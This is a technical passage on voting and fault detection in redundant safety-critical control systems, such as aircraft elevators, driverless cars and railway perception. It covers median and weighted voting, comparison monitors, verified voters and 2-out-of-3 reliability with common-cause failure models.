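The simplest blend is the mean, (*a* + *b* + *c*)/3. For 2.0, 2.1 and 9.0 degrees it gives 4.37, more than twice the output of either agreeing channel. The mean moves by one degree for every three degrees of error in a single channel. If the third channel failed at 30 degrees instead of 9, the mean would be 11.37 and the median would still be 2.1. Averaging is useful when all channels are healthy and their errors are small and random, because the errors partly cancel.

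A weighted average gives some channels more influence than others:

1. Assign each channel a weight, *w*₁, *w*₂ and *w*₃.
2. Output (*w*₁*a* + *w*₂*b* + *w*₃*c*)/(*w*₁ + *w*₂ + *w*₃).

The difficulty is in choosing the weights. Latif-Shabgahi and colleagues calculate them afresh in each cycle from the distances between the channels. For two outputs a distance *d* apart, their degree of agreement is

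*s* = 1/(1 + (*d*/*k*)^*q*)

where *k* is the distance at which agreement has fallen to one half and *q* sets how sharply it falls. Each channel's weight is its average agreement with the other two. With *k* = 1 degree and *q* = 2, the proposals of 2.0 and 2.1 each get a weight of about 0.51 and the proposal of 9.0 a weight of about 0.02, so the output is 2.19 degrees. With *q* = 1, the outlier keeps more influence and the output is 2.80. With *q* = 4, it is 2.05, almost the midpoint of the agreeing pair. A large *q* thus makes the rule behave like a majority within a tolerance, but without the sudden jump at the threshold.

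Other schemes weight each channel by its past agreement with the others, or by the confidence it reports in its own output. The extreme form of confidence weighting passes on only the output of the channel reporting the highest confidence.

### When no two channels agree

The rules differ most when no two proposals agree. The table compares them for the running example and for three proposals that are all far apart. The tolerance is 1 degree, and the distance weights use *k* = 1 and *q* = 2.

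| Rule | Output for 2.0°, 2.1°, 9.0° | Output for 2°, 5°, 9° |
|---|---|---|
| Exact majority | None | None |
| Majority within a tolerance, mean as fallback | 2.05° | 5.33° |
| Middle value | 2.1° | 5° |
| Mean | 4.37° | 5.33° |
| Average weighted by distance | 2.19° | 4.88° |

In the last column, four rules produce a plausible angle of about 5 degrees, but the angle alone doesn't show that the channels disagree. If the correct angle is 2 degrees, all four rules are wrong by about 3 degrees. A voter that always produces an output therefore needs separate logic to detect disagreement.

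Karimi, Zarafshan and colleagues (2012) write in *Exact Parallel Plurality Voting Algorithm for Totally Ordered Object Space Fault-Tolerant Systems* that many safety-critical systems use majority, plurality or median voting because these rules select an existing output, whereas an average may match none of its inputs. Plurality voting accepts the output of the largest group of agreeing channels. With three channels, any group of two is a majority, so plurality and majority voting give the same result.

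A voter can instead repeat its last trusted output. *A Correct by Construction Fault Tolerant Voter for Input Selection* (AP, Babu and John, 2025) presents such a voter for redundant avionics sensors and proves its properties with Rocq, a program that checks mathematical proofs. In each cycle, the voter follows one chosen sensor. If that sensor has a brief fault, the voter repeats the last trusted reading and reports how many cycles old it is. If the sensor has failed permanently and the voter cannot identify any other as healthy, it marks its state as unidentifiable and holds the old reading for a limited time, in case the others recover. The design assumes that the measured quantity changes little between cycles, which is reasonable for airspeed or altitude. But a command may have to change quickly, for instance when a gust hits, and the last command would then be a response to earlier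 conditions.

A voter can also report that it has no decision. Hitt and Mulcare describe voters that send an "unsafe" signal when the errors are too large to identify a correct value. They count a result as reliable if the output is correct and the voter sent no such signal, and as safe if the output is correct or the voter sent the signal. A voter that sends the signal more often can therefore score higher on safety and lower on reliability. *Examining Redundancy in the Context of Safe Machine Learning* (2020) reports an experiment with the same consequence for neural networks, in which a vote between two differing networks added "undecided" to the possible results.

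Tests with artificial errors show the trade-off. Bass, Latif-Shabgahi and Bennett compared seven voting algorithms in a simulated three-channel system with errors in several channels at once. Majority and plurality voting produced the fewest catastrophic errors. Latif-Shabgahi and colleagues tested their distance-weighted average by adding errors to all three channels in each of 10,000 voting cycles and counting how often the output was within 0.5 of the true value. For small errors, their rule gave between 1 and 12 percent more correct outputs than an older weighted average. Versions with a low *q*, which let an outlier keep the most influence, did best. The researchers did not count how often the voter passed on a dangerous output. They note that majority voting within a tolerance is known to be less reliable than weighted averaging but safer.

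A train's voter can safely stop issuing commands because the train can stop, but an aircraft's elevator has no safe default angle. Mid-value selection suits the elevator because it always produces a command and limits the effect of one bad channel.

### When the middle value is the wrong command

The proof above guarantees a command between two correct ones, but a command in that range can still be wrong. Suppose a driverless car approaches an obstacle in the middle of a wide road. One channel outputs a steering angle of −12 degrees (left), another outputs +12 degrees (right), and a third, which has missed the obstacle, outputs 0. The first two are correct, so the condition of the proof holds, but the median is 0 and the car drives straight into the obstacle.

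The mean and the distance-weighted average of −12, 0 and +12 are also 0. Exact majority voting at least signals that there is no result, but if the system then holds the last command and the car was driving straight, the output is again 0.

For an aircraft elevator making small corrections, the acceptable angles usually form one unbroken range, so any angle between two acceptable ones is also acceptable. When a vehicle steers around an obstacle, there are two separate acceptable ranges, and a steering angle between them leads to a collision. This second case is more likely with neural channels because engineers tend to use networks for tasks such as driving from camera images, where several different actions can be right. Networks with different training may also respond differently to the same obstacle, with one passing on the left and another on the right.

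A related problem is that a voter can produce a command no channel proposed if it takes the median of each part of the command separately. For example, three channels might propose (0, 2), (1, 0) and (2, 1), where the first number sets steering and the second sets braking. The median of each setting is 1, so the voter's command is (1, 1). This combines the steering of the second channel, which proposed no braking, with the braking of the third, which proposed steering twice as sharply. The combination might work, but none of the channels has calculated where it leads.

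The same mixing can happen over time. Hitt and Mulcare point out that a mid-value voter makes a separate selection each cycle, so its output may come from a different channel each time. This has no visible effect when the channels follow the same plan with small differences, but if they follow different plans, the machine may carry out the beginning of one and the middle of another.

### Voting on whole manoeuvres

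One remedy is to choose one complete plan and carry it out unchanged. The steering and braking then come from the same plan, and the command cannot fall between a left turn and a right turn. In *Better Safe Than Sorry* (2024), the options are driving manoeuvres lasting about 5 to 20 seconds, such as changing lanes or crossing a junction. The system checks the planned commands and has fallbacks if something fails.

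A majority vote among plans can choose the wrong one. *Characterization and Mitigation of Insufficiencies in Automated Driving Systems* (2024) gives an example with three driving channels called red, green and blue. Green and blue plan to continue straight ahead. Red plans to stop for a pedestrian in front of the car, and only red is right. A majority vote would choose to continue, and the car would hit the pedestrian.

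In Daruma, the design proposed there, each channel supplies a trajectory and a world model, its estimate of where the road and the other objects are. The system tests each of the three trajectories for hazards in each of the three world models, nine combinations in all. Green's trajectory looks safe in green's own model but leads to a collision in red's, so the system finds the hazard even though only one channel has detected it. In the earlier steering example, driving straight ahead would cause a collision in two of the three models, while a turn to either side could be safe in all of them.

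A single world model has this much influence even when it is wrong. If red had reported a pedestrian who was not there, its model would have counted against the other two plans in the same way. The designer therefore has to choose how much weight the arbitration rule gives one channel's warning. If one warning is always enough, the channels' false alarms add up, as they do when a train brakes for either of two detectors. The method cannot detect a hazard missing from all three models. It also requires channels that produce a world model, so it cannot use a network that turns camera images directly into a steering angle.

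When two plans are equally good, the arbiter has to stick with its choice. If it alternated between −12 and +12 degrees every cycle, the car would on average go straight. The arbiter in *The Safety Shell* (2023), another architecture for automated driving, takes its previous selection into account and avoids switching rapidly between two channels with safe trajectories. Some risk on the selected trajectory is not enough to trigger an immediate switch, and over time the arbiter uses the designers' preferred channel more. This rule breaks ties sensibly, but it makes the system more like a monitored main channel with backups than a vote among equals.

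### Why confidence is a risky weight

Many neural networks produce a confidence score, but giving the more confident network more influence is risky because each network computes its score with the same weights and from the same input as its output. An unfamiliar input can therefore make both wrong at once.

Confidence weighting also loses the protection that the median provides. Suppose two channels output 2.0 and 2.1 degrees, each with a confidence of 0.6, and the third outputs 9.0 degrees with a confidence of 1.0. The weighted average is 5.21 degrees, worse than the plain mean of 4.37. A voter that selects the most confident channel would output 9.0. One channel can therefore override the other two if it produces a wrong output with high enough confidence. An attacker who can raise a network's confidence can make that network override the others in the same way.

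Weighting networks by past agreement has a different weakness, because it can give a high weight to a network in conditions it has never encountered. A network might agree with the other channels through a thousand hours of ordinary flight before ice forms on the wings for the first time. If the ice causes an error in its output, the network's weight will be at its highest when the error begins, even though its record contains no evidence about ice.

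*Using N-Version Architectures for Railway Segmentation with Deep Neural Networks* (2025) compares a confidence-based vote with a majority vote on real images. The study covers perception only. Its networks mark which pixels of a picture from the driver's cab show the track ahead, and nothing in the experiment controls a train. The researchers trained three networks of different design on the same data and tested them on 2,328 images from a railway line in Norway. They measured quality by overlap, which is the area marked as track in both the network's output and a human-made mask, divided by the area marked in either, so a perfect match scores 1.

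Maximum-confidence voting passes on the whole prediction of the network with the highest confidence. Pixel majority voting marks a pixel as track if at least two of the three networks do.

| Result on the test images | Maximum-confidence voting | Pixel majority voting |
|---|---|---|
| Selected the best single prediction | 56.9% | Does not apply |
| Selected the worst single prediction | Just over 10% | Does not apply |
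| Scored higher than the best network | Impossible by design | 32% |
| Scored higher than the middle network | Not reported as such | Almost 85% |
| Scored lower than the worst network | Impossible by design | 13 images, by at most 0.01 |

The confidence rule failed most seriously in a tunnel. Two of the networks found at least part of the poorly lit track, but the third found none and reported a confidence of 1.0, so the system selected its empty prediction. This can happen partly because the confidence score rises when a network gives background pixels a very low probability of being track, and a network that detects only background can do this across the whole picture. Each network made confident errors of this kind in 5 to 10 of the test images, but the vote selected one only in the tunnel.

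Confidence values were not comparable between networks. High values overstated accuracy for the two larger networks and understated it for the smallest. A conventional channel may have no confidence value, so a vote that combines it with neural networks would need an invented one.

The researchers found confidence more useful when combined with agreement. They multiplied the confidence of the combined prediction by the average overlap between pairs of networks, and proposed that the train should slow down or stop if the result was below 0.56. This would have caught the tunnel error. An empty prediction has no overlap with the other two, so two of the three overlaps are zero and the average of all three is at most one third, which keeps the result below 0.56 even with a confidence of 1.0. The safeguard would not have helped if all three networks had confidently missed the track, because it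 depends on disagreement.

Pixel majority voting did well because the networks often made different mistakes. In one image, each network marked an extra patch of track to the left of the real track, but the patches were in different places, so the vote removed them. Like the component-wise median, which decided steering and braking separately, the vote decides each pixel separately and can produce a result that no channel proposed. This is often an advantage for a track map, because each pixel has its own right answer, but it can be a problem for a driving command, because its parts have to fit one another.

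The percentages are also weak evidence about dangerous errors. The two larger networks already scored above 0.98 on more than half of the images, so many of the improvements were small. The researchers did not test whether the improvements were statistically significant, and most of the test images showed simple scenes. They also set the thresholds for marking a pixel and for accepting a prediction on the same images they used for testing, which may make the results somewhat too favourable. They acknowledge that overlap is not enough to judge safety and that measuring the error in the track's centre line would be more useful.

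## How a disagreeing channel is detected and removed

Mid-value selection stops a single bad channel from moving the elevator far, but it leaves that channel connected. If C is stuck at 14 degrees and B later fails at 12, the selector outputs 12, the middle of 2, 12 and 14. The system therefore has to find C and remove it before a second channel fails. The *comparison monitor* is the logic that does this. It measures the differences between channels and declares a fault when a difference is too large for too long.

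### The steps of a comparison monitor

A typical monitor for three channels goes through these steps in every control cycle:

1. Align the samples in time, so that all three outputs belong to the same moment.
2. Calculate the three differences between pairs of channels.
3. Compare each difference with a threshold *T*.
4. If a channel differs from both of the others by more than *T*, add one to that channel's count. Otherwise, reset its count to zero.
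5. When a count reaches a limit *N*, latch the fault, which means recording it so that later agreement does not erase it.
6. Remove the channel from the vote and disconnect its output.
7. Apply the rules for two channels from then on.

Suppose *T* is 1 degree, *N* is 3 and channels A, B and C output 2.0, 2.1 and 14 degrees. C differs from the others by about 12 degrees, so its count rises in every cycle. At 50 cycles a second, the monitor removes C within 60 milliseconds of its failure. Until then, the median keeps the elevator near 2 degrees.

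Step 4 requires two large differences because a single one doesn't identify which channel is at fault. In the earlier example of 2.0, 2.9 and 3.7 degrees, it could be either the first or the last. Kim, Vouk and McAllister (1998) warn that such partial agreement becomes a worse problem as the number of versions grows.

Poor time alignment can make identical channels disagree. If a gust makes the command rise at 20 degrees a second and B's sample is 20 milliseconds older than A's, the two differ by 0.4 degrees. The designer has to synchronise the channels or widen the threshold. In *N-Version Software Demonstration for Digital Flight Controls*, Mulcare and Barton (1987) synchronised four independently written versions of a flight-control program by making them wait for one another at every point where a voter compared their results.

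Some designers have instead proposed introducing a time difference on purpose. *Detection of Faults and Software Reliability Analysis* (Knight, 1987) includes a paper by Knight and Paul Ammann that describes a scheme in which two versions receive data from adjacent cycles, in the hope that they will not both fail on the same input. The system must then correct for the time difference before comparing the outputs.

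### Choosing the threshold and the count

Healthy channels rarely match exactly, because their sensors are noisy. If the difference between two healthy channels follows a normal distribution around zero and the threshold is three standard deviations, the difference exceeds the threshold with probability 0.0027. At 50 comparisons a second, or 180,000 an hour, this happens about 486 times an hour.

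A monitor that acted on a single exceedance would raise about 486 false alarms an hour, too many to be useful. Requiring three exceedances in a row reduces the expected number to 180,000 × 0.0027³, or about 0.0035 an hour, roughly one every 280 hours. Requiring a fourth would reduce it to about one every 100,000 hours and add only 20 milliseconds to the detection time.

The threshold involves a harder trade-off. The table shows calculated values for one pair of channels and a limit of three disagreements in a row. The last column is the average time to detect a lasting error of three standard deviations in one channel.

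| Threshold, in standard deviations | Exceedances an hour, healthy pair | Three in a row, per hour | Time to detect the error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 8,190 | 17 | 0.09 s |
| 3 | 486 | 0.0035 | 0.28 s |
| 4 | 11 | 0.00000005 | 5.9 s |

Some faults go undetected for a while at any reasonable threshold. A channel stuck at zero agrees with the others as long as the correct angle is close to zero. In calm air, the fault can stay hidden for hours until a gust requires a large command, and a second channel may have failed by then.

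The monitor can also miss intermittent faults if its count resets to zero after each good cycle. If a channel is wrong in two cycles out of every three, the count never reaches 3. The monitor can instead subtract one for each good cycle. The count then goes 1, 2, 1, 2, 3, and the monitor removes the channel in the fifth cycle.

The figures for three exceedances in a row all assume that successive samples are independent, so that one exceedance does not make the next more likely. Slowly changing noise breaks this assumption. If each exceedance has a 0.9 probability of being followed by another, the 486 exceedances an hour come in about 49 bursts, and 81 percent of the bursts last at least three cycles. The healthy pair would then produce about 39 false faults an hour instead of 0.0035.

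### Why a network and a conventional law trip the monitor

A neural network and a conventional law violate the assumption more severely, because they differ persistently by design. In the earlier example, the network proposes 4 degrees in gusts and the conventional law proposes 2 degrees. If a gust lasts two seconds, the difference exceeds a 1-degree threshold in 100 successive comparisons. With two conventional channels in the vote, the monitor removes the network even though it is working as the engineers intended. Because the monitor latches the fault, the aircraft loses a healthy channel for the rest of the flight and has no spare if a conventional channel then fails.

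Adjusting the settings does not solve this. A limit of 150 cycles would keep the network connected through the gust, but the monitor would then take three seconds to remove a failed channel. Widening the threshold, like widening the voter's tolerance, would let harmful departures through along with helpful ones. A threshold that widened in gusts would need a reliable gust measurement, and it would give the least protection when the network departed most from the conventional law.

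Comparing each network with an exact copy on another computer is more promising. If both copies receive the same inputs and do the arithmetic in the same way, their outputs should match, so the threshold can be very tight. The comparison then detects burnt-out parts and flipped bits without reacting to the network's intended behaviour. The network's systematic errors would still need a separate safeguard, such as a Simplex monitor.

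### Correct channels on different branches

Even conventional channels can differ sharply when none of them has failed. Brilliant, Knight and Leveson (1989), in *The consistent comparison problem in N-version software*, showed that this can happen whenever programs make decisions by comparing numbers of limited precision. Suppose an automatic landing system starts to raise the nose when the aircraft is less than 15 metres above the runway. One channel calculates a height of 14.999999 metres and commands 5 degrees of elevator to raise the nose. Another does the same arithmetic in a different order, gets 15.000001 metres, and commands 1 degree to continue the descent. Both programs are correct, but their commands differ by 4 degrees.

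Rounding the heights to the nearest tenth of a metre only moves the boundary. A calculated height of 14.949999 metres becomes 14.9, and 14.950001 becomes 15.0, so two channels on either side of 14.95 metres still make different decisions. Brilliant and colleagues concluded that no method can guarantee consistency when separate versions compare the results of such calculations.

When the channels split on a single yes-or-no decision, two of the three still agree, but a second decision can lead all three to give different commands. For example, if A continues the descent while B and C raise the nose, and B and C then disagree about whether the aircraft is too fast, the commands might be 1, 5 and 8 degrees. The voter then finds no majority, even though no channel has failed.

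The persistence count helps when the disagreement is brief. An aircraft descending at 3 metres a second is 6 centimetres lower in the next cycle, and by then all the channels are below 15 metres. The count cannot help when a program makes a decision once and remembers it. If each channel checks at 60 metres whether the aircraft is well enough aligned to land, one may continue the landing while another begins a climb, and their commands will then continue to differ.

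Differences in training can make channels disagree over a much wider range of inputs than rounding errors do. A network trained on pilots' landings might begin to raise the nose at 18 metres, while the conventional control law begins at 15. If the aircraft is descending at 3 metres a second, they disagree for one second, or 50 comparisons. A network's output usually changes continuously with its inputs, so a rounding difference rarely causes a jump in an elevator angle. It can cause a jump when software turns a network's score into a decision, for example by reporting an obstacle whenever the score is above 0.5.

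One remedy is for the channels to agree on the height first and then use that value for the decision. This works if every channel calculates a height, but a network that turns camera images directly into an elevator angle has no height to share. In *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multiversion Programming*, Knight and Leveson (1986) tested 27 independently written programs and gave all the programmers the same function for comparing real numbers. Sharing the function reduces differences from rounding, but an error in it would affect every version.

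The problem can also appear when every channel runs the same program. In their paper, Ammann and Knight consider copies of a single program that receive slightly different inputs, and note that voting becomes complicated when the copies follow different paths. The same can happen to three copies of a network that each read their own sensors.

### Drift and equalisation

A channel with internal memory can drift away from the others. The simple control law described earlier multiplies an accumulated pitch-rate error by a constant. Suppose that constant is 0.5 and one channel's sensor reads 0.01 degrees per second higher than the others. Each second, the channel's total drifts by 0.01 degrees and its elevator command by 0.005 degrees. After 200 seconds, the command differs by 1 degree, enough to trip the monitor, although the sensor error is negligible.

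If that channel controlled the aircraft alone, feedback would stop the drift, because the channel would measure the aircraft's response to the changing command and correct itself. In a vote, the aircraft follows another channel's command, so the small sensor error keeps adding up. The same effect can make a conventional control law's command drift away from that of a network that is in control. If the network holds a slightly different pitch rate from the one the law aims for, the law's accumulated error grows for as long as the difference lasts.

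The usual remedy is *equalisation*, which continually pulls each channel's total towards a shared value such as the median. If a command drifts at *d* degrees a second, and the correction removes a fraction *k* of the gap each second, the gap settles where the two effects balance:

gap = *d*/*k*

With *d* = 0.005 and *k* = 0.1, the gap settles at 0.05 degrees, far below the threshold.

Equalisation can hide real faults in the same way. If a failing part makes the command drift at 0.08 degrees a second, the gap would pass 1 degree after 12.5 seconds without equalisation, but with equalisation it settles at 0.8 degrees and the monitor never trips. Equalising to the mean is riskier, because a channel frozen at a wrong value pulls the healthy ones towards it. Designers can limit the size of the correction and raise an alarm if it stays at the limit, but the channels still influence one another.

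Mulcare and Barton used a stronger form of correction, in which the software replaced any channel value outside the permitted limits with the voted value so that the error did not spread into later calculations. A channel can recover from a brief fault this way, but two channels that share an error can overwrite the correct value in the third. The demonstration ran all four versions on a single computer and not in real time, so it did not test whether separate flight computers could exchange values fast enough.

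Neither method works easily on a network with internal memory. Differently trained networks may each store a list of numbers from cycle to cycle, but numbers in the same position on each list need not represent the same thing, so their median is meaningless.

### A formally verified voter

AP and colleagues built a monitor of this kind into their verified voter, which selects among redundant sensor readings. Each sensor supplies a reading and a report on its own health. A healthy reading lies within δ of the true value. Two healthy readings can therefore differ by up to 2δ, so the voter treats only a larger difference as evidence of a fault. The designer also sets the persistence limit and the maximum number of sensors that can be faulty at once, not counting those the voter has already isolated.

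Suppose at most one of three sensors, A, B and C, is faulty, and C's reading is more than 2δ from both A's and B's. At least one of A and B is healthy, so its reading is within δ of the true value. C's reading must then be more than δ from the true value, so C is faulty.

Smaller errors can be impossible to detect. Suppose δ is 2 knots, two airspeed sensors read 202 knots and the third reads 206. All three are healthy if the true speed is 204 knots, but the third is wrong by 6 knots, or 3δ, if the true speed is 200. Comparing the readings cannot show which case is true. With enough working sensors, the voter therefore has to flag every reading that is wrong by more than 3δ and clear every reading within δ of the true value, but it may either flag or clear a reading whose error falls between those limits.

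AP and colleagues wrote 16 requirements for how the voter identifies faults, isolates sensors and produces its output. The voter counts the consecutive cycles in which it cannot clear a sensor, and permanently isolates the sensor when the count reaches the persistence limit. It outputs only readings that it has cleared, and switches to another sensor only after isolating the one it was using. The requirements also limit the age of a repeated reading. With a limit of three cycles at 50 cycles a second, a reading marked valid is at most 40 milliseconds old. If the voter cannot identify any healthy sensor, it may repeat a reading for up to 80 milliseconds.

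The researchers used Rocq to prove that the requirements are consistent and that the voter's program satisfies them all. Rocq automatically translated the program into 362 lines of ordinary code that runs in about 3 milliseconds per cycle. Much of the earlier work produced only a verified model, which engineers still had to turn into a program. *Formal Specification and Verification of a Fault-Masking and Transient-Recovery Model* (Rushby, 1991) is an early example of a verified model for flight control.

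The guarantee applies only when the sensors are synchronized and the connections that carry their readings to the voter do not fail. It does not cover faults that give different receivers conflicting copies of a message, or more simultaneous faults than the designer's limit. The proof therefore does not rule out a case where ice blocks two of three airspeed sensors, both give the same wrong reading, and the voter isolates the healthy one.

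Using the voter for commands would raise another problem, because δ is a distance from a single true value, and a command may not have one. The program could meet every requirement and still isolate the network that responds better to gusts.

### What the remaining two channels may do

A false alarm does more harm after a channel has been removed, because it can then cause the loss of the whole function rather than just one of three channels. One large difference is enough to cause this, whereas step 4 required two.

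After the verified voter isolates one of three sensors, it continues normally as long as the other two agree. If they disagree by more than 2δ, it repeats the last trusted reading and raises both sensors' counts. When the counts reach the persistence limit, it isolates both sensors and marks its output as invalid. If one of the two reports that it is faulty, the voter can briefly use the other's reading, because the designer has assumed at most one fault at a time. Once the voter isolates the faulty sensor, it marks its output as invalid, because it needs at least two sensors to guarantee a correct result when one may be faulty.

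When the last two channels disagree, a fail-safe machine can stop. Aircraft designers must instead decide beforehand whether to rely on self-tests, give one channel precedence or switch to a backup outside the vote. If the remaining pair is a network and a conventional law, the old disagreement threshold may no longer be suitable. A strong gust could then make the monitor declare a disagreement and trigger the chosen measure even though both channels are healthy.

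Designers also have to decide whether a removed channel may return. A channel removed because of one flipped bit could restart, copy its internal values from the others, and restore the full vote. But if the fault is intermittent, it may recur at a worse moment.

### A single failure that stopped a gas turbine

A 2oo3 system can shut down a machine after one channel fails, even though the other two still work. Reliabilityweb's *Why a Single Safety Controller Failure Triggered a Gas Turbine Trip*, a trade-press account by reliability engineer Nguyen Khac Sau, describes such a case. Three controllers, R, S and T, protected a gas turbine that drove a generator. Any two were supposed to be enough to keep it running.

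Over about ten minutes, R began to miss its time limits and lost synchronisation with S and T. The system reported mismatches in the vote, and then communication with the input and output modules timed out. The system classified the failure as dangerous and unrecoverable, and R disabled its own outputs, as programmed. According to Reliabilityweb, this forced all the safety channels to their safe values, and the turbine stopped. The shutdown response also caused fire, gas and emergency-button signals to appear in the log all at once, although there was no fire or gas leak.

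In a simple vote, S and T would have outvoted R if it alone had called for a shutdown. The turbine stopped because of how the system reacted to R's failure, and that reaction is a separate design choice from the voting rule. Nguyen Khac Sau considers the shutdown correct, citing the manufacturer's guide and the industrial safety standard IEC 61508, and argues that a 2oo3 system tolerates a fault only while its controllers stay synchronised. The article is one engineer's account of one event, and it does not make clear why the agreement between S and T could not keep the turbine running.

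An unnecessary stop interrupts a turbine's production, but disabling all three channels of an aircraft's elevator control would leave the pilot without pitch control. According to the article, operators might have prevented the turbine shutdown by acting on the early synchronisation alarms. An aircraft's monitor would have to act on such alarms automatically, by disconnecting channel R while S and T kept control.

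## How much a 2-out-of-3 vote reduces the probability of failure

If the voter works, a 2-out-of-3 system fails only when at least two channels are wrong at once. Its advantage over a single channel therefore depends on how often each channel fails and how often the failures coincide. The standard formula assumes that the channels fail independently. That assumption is a fair approximation for burnt-out parts in separate computers, but it can be badly wrong for neural networks that make mistakes under the same conditions.

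### Three equal, independent channels

Suppose each channel has the same probability *p* of failing during a flight. The vote can fail in two ways:

- Exactly two channels fail. A particular pair fails while the third channel works with probability *p*²(1 − *p*). There are three pairs, so the total is 3*p*²(1 − *p*).
- All three channels fail, with probability *p*³.

Adding the two gives

3*p*²(1 − *p*) + *p*³ = 3*p*² − 2*p*³

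At *p* = 0.01, the vote fails with probability 0.000298, about 34 times less often than a single channel. Schematex's *2-out-of-3 voting fault tree*, a worked example from the makers of a diagramming tool, uses *p* = 0.02 and gets 0.001184. Doubling *p* makes the vote fail about four times as often.

Voting reduces the probability of failure much more when the channels are reliable. At *p* = 0.1, the vote fails with probability 0.028, only 3.6 times less often than one channel. At *p* = 0.5, it fails as often as one channel, and above 0.5 it fails more often because the majority is usually wrong.

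The formula counts any two wrong channels as a failure, even if their outputs differ. This is too pessimistic for mid-value selection, which tolerates two errors in opposite directions. If errors in the two directions are equally likely, half of the double failures are harmless, and the probability of failure at *p* = 0.01 falls to about 0.00015. A designer cannot count on this reduction when the errors share a cause.

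### Reliability over time

The longer a system runs without repair, the more likely each channel is to have failed. If a channel fails at a constant rate λ, the probability that it still works after time *t* is e^(−λ*t*). Putting *p* = 1 − e^(−λ*t*) into the formula above gives the probability that the vote has failed. Subtracting the result from 1 gives the probability that it still works:

*R* = 3e^(−2λ*t*) − 2e^(−3λ*t*)

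The table uses a rate of one failure per 10,000 hours.

| Hours without repair | One channel has failed | The vote has failed |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.0010 | 0.000003 |
| 100 | 0.010 | 0.0003 |
| 1,000 | 0.095 | 0.025 |
| 6,931 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 10,000 | 0.63 | 0.69 |

The two probabilities are equal when each channel has a 50% chance of having failed. This happens when e^(−λ*t*) = 1/2, so *t* = ln 2/λ, or 6,931 hours here. After that, three channels with a 2-out-of-3 vote are less reliable than a single channel.

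The three-channel system lasts 8,333 hours on average, compared with 10,000 for a single channel. The first failure comes after an average of 3,333 hours, because any of the three channels can fail. The second comes an average of 5,000 hours later and leaves only one working channel, which is too few for a majority.

A 2oo3 vote is thus very effective for a short flight but poor for a long period without maintenance. If mechanics replace failed channels between flights, every flight starts at the top of the table, but they can replace only the channels they know have failed. With a hidden fault, such as a channel stuck at zero, the aircraft may start many flights with only two working channels.

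### What a failure probability means for a network

A network with fixed weights does not wear out like a hardware part, and it always gives the same answer to the same inputs. Its failure still has a probability because nobody knows which inputs will come next. *Modelling software design diversity* (Littlewood, Popov and Strigini, 2001) treats conventional software this way. A program always fails on certain inputs, and its probability of failure is the probability that the next input is one of them. An input here means a whole episode, such as a gust from beginning to end, because a program's response can depend on earlier sensor readings.

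The same reasoning applies to a network, so *p* depends on both the network and its surroundings. Suppose a network always fails when ice forms on the wings and never otherwise. If ice forms on 1 percent of flights, *p* is 0.01. On a colder route where ice forms on 5 percent of flights, the same network has a *p* of 0.05. A figure from one operating domain therefore does not apply to another, and even within one domain, establishing a small *p* takes a great deal of testing.

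### Unequal channels

A neural and a conventional channel are unlikely to fail equally often. If independent channels fail with probabilities *p*₁, *p*₂ and *p*₃, the vote fails with probability

*p*₁*p*₂ + *p*₁*p*₃ + *p*₂*p*₃ − 2*p*₁*p*₂*p*₃

The first three terms are the probabilities that both channels in each pair fail. Together they count the failure of all three channels three times, so the last term subtracts it twice.

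Suppose a conventional channel fails with probability 0.001 and two networks each fail with probability 0.02, all independently. The vote fails with probability 0.00044, less than half as often as the conventional channel alone. If the networks each fail with probability 0.05, the vote fails with probability 0.0026, and the aircraft would be safer with the conventional channel alone. Nearly all of that 0.0026 comes from both networks failing together, which happens with probability 0.05 × 0.05 = 0.0025.

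The vote is as reliable as the conventional channel alone when each network fails with probability 0.031. This limit is roughly the square root of the conventional channel's failure probability. If that probability fell to 0.0001, the vote would be an improvement only if each network failed less than about once in a hundred flights.

With two conventional channels and one network, the vote is less sensitive to the network's quality. The vote fails with probability 0.00004 if the network's failure probability is 0.02, and 0.0001 if it is 0.05. Even if the network were always wrong, the vote's failure probability would rise only to 0.002, because both conventional channels would then have to work. With a very poor network, however, the vote is less reliable than one conventional channel alone, which fails with probability 0.001.

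These figures measure only how often the system fails, so a network that handles gusts better does not improve them unless the designer counts a poor response to gusts as a failure.

### The beta-factor model

The simplest way to include shared causes is the beta-factor model, which engineers in the nuclear industry introduced in 1974. It assumes that a fraction β of each channel's failures comes from a cause that disables every channel at once, and that the rest are independent. In *Common Cause Failures in Safety Instrumented Systems*, Hauge, Hoem and colleagues (2015) split the failure rate λ into a shared part, βλ, and an independent part, (1 − β)λ.

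With probabilities instead of rates, the vote fails if the shared cause occurs, or if it does not and at least two channels fail on their own. With *q* = (1 − β)*p* for the independent part, the result is

β*p* + (1 − β*p*)(3*q*² − 2*q*³)

For *p* = 0.01 and β = 0.1, the shared cause contributes 0.001 and the independent failures about 0.00024. The total of 0.00124 is more than four times the failure probability with fully independent channels, even though nine failures in ten are independent.

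| Failure probability of each channel | Vote with independent channels | Vote with β = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.028 | 0.033 |
| 0.01 | 0.0003 | 0.0012 |
| 0.001 | 0.000003 | 0.0001 |

The shared cause matters most when the channels are reliable. In the last row, it accounts for 98 percent of the vote's failures. The vote fails with probability at least β*p*, so it can be at most 1/β times as reliable as one channel, which is ten times here. Only reducing β raises this limit; improving the channels or adding more does not.

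The model crudely assumes that a shared cause always disables all the channels. A cause that disables only two of three channels defeats a 2oo3 vote, but not a system that needs just one working channel. SINTEF's *Use of the PDS method for railway applications* describes a method that adds a factor for the voting arrangement, so different arrangements get different common-cause failure rates.

### Where values of beta come from

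Engineers rarely have enough records of joint failures to calculate β for a new system, so the industrial safety standard IEC 61508 provides a checklist of 37 questions about eight kinds of defence against common-cause failure. Each answer has a score, and the total determines β. *Towards An Improved β-factor Estimation for Safety-Critical Railway Systems* (Govardhan Rao, 2026) argues that this method often gives overly cautious values and reflects the technology available when experts wrote the questions. The paper also reviews past railway safety events and finds that most common-cause failures arose from how people operated the systems, whereas the checklist concentrates on design.

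Field data from the oil and gas industry suggest the opposite error, with β set too low. Hauge and colleagues reviewed about 12,000 maintenance notifications from six installations and proposed β values of 11 to 20 percent for valves, detectors and measuring instruments, compared with 5 to 7 percent in an industry handbook. For pressure, level, temperature and flow instruments, the value rose from 6 to 15 percent. At *p* = 0.01, that change would double the failure probability of a 2oo3 vote, from 0.0009 to 0.0017. The installations differed widely, and some had no common-cause failures for certain types of equipment, so a measured average may not suit a particular site.

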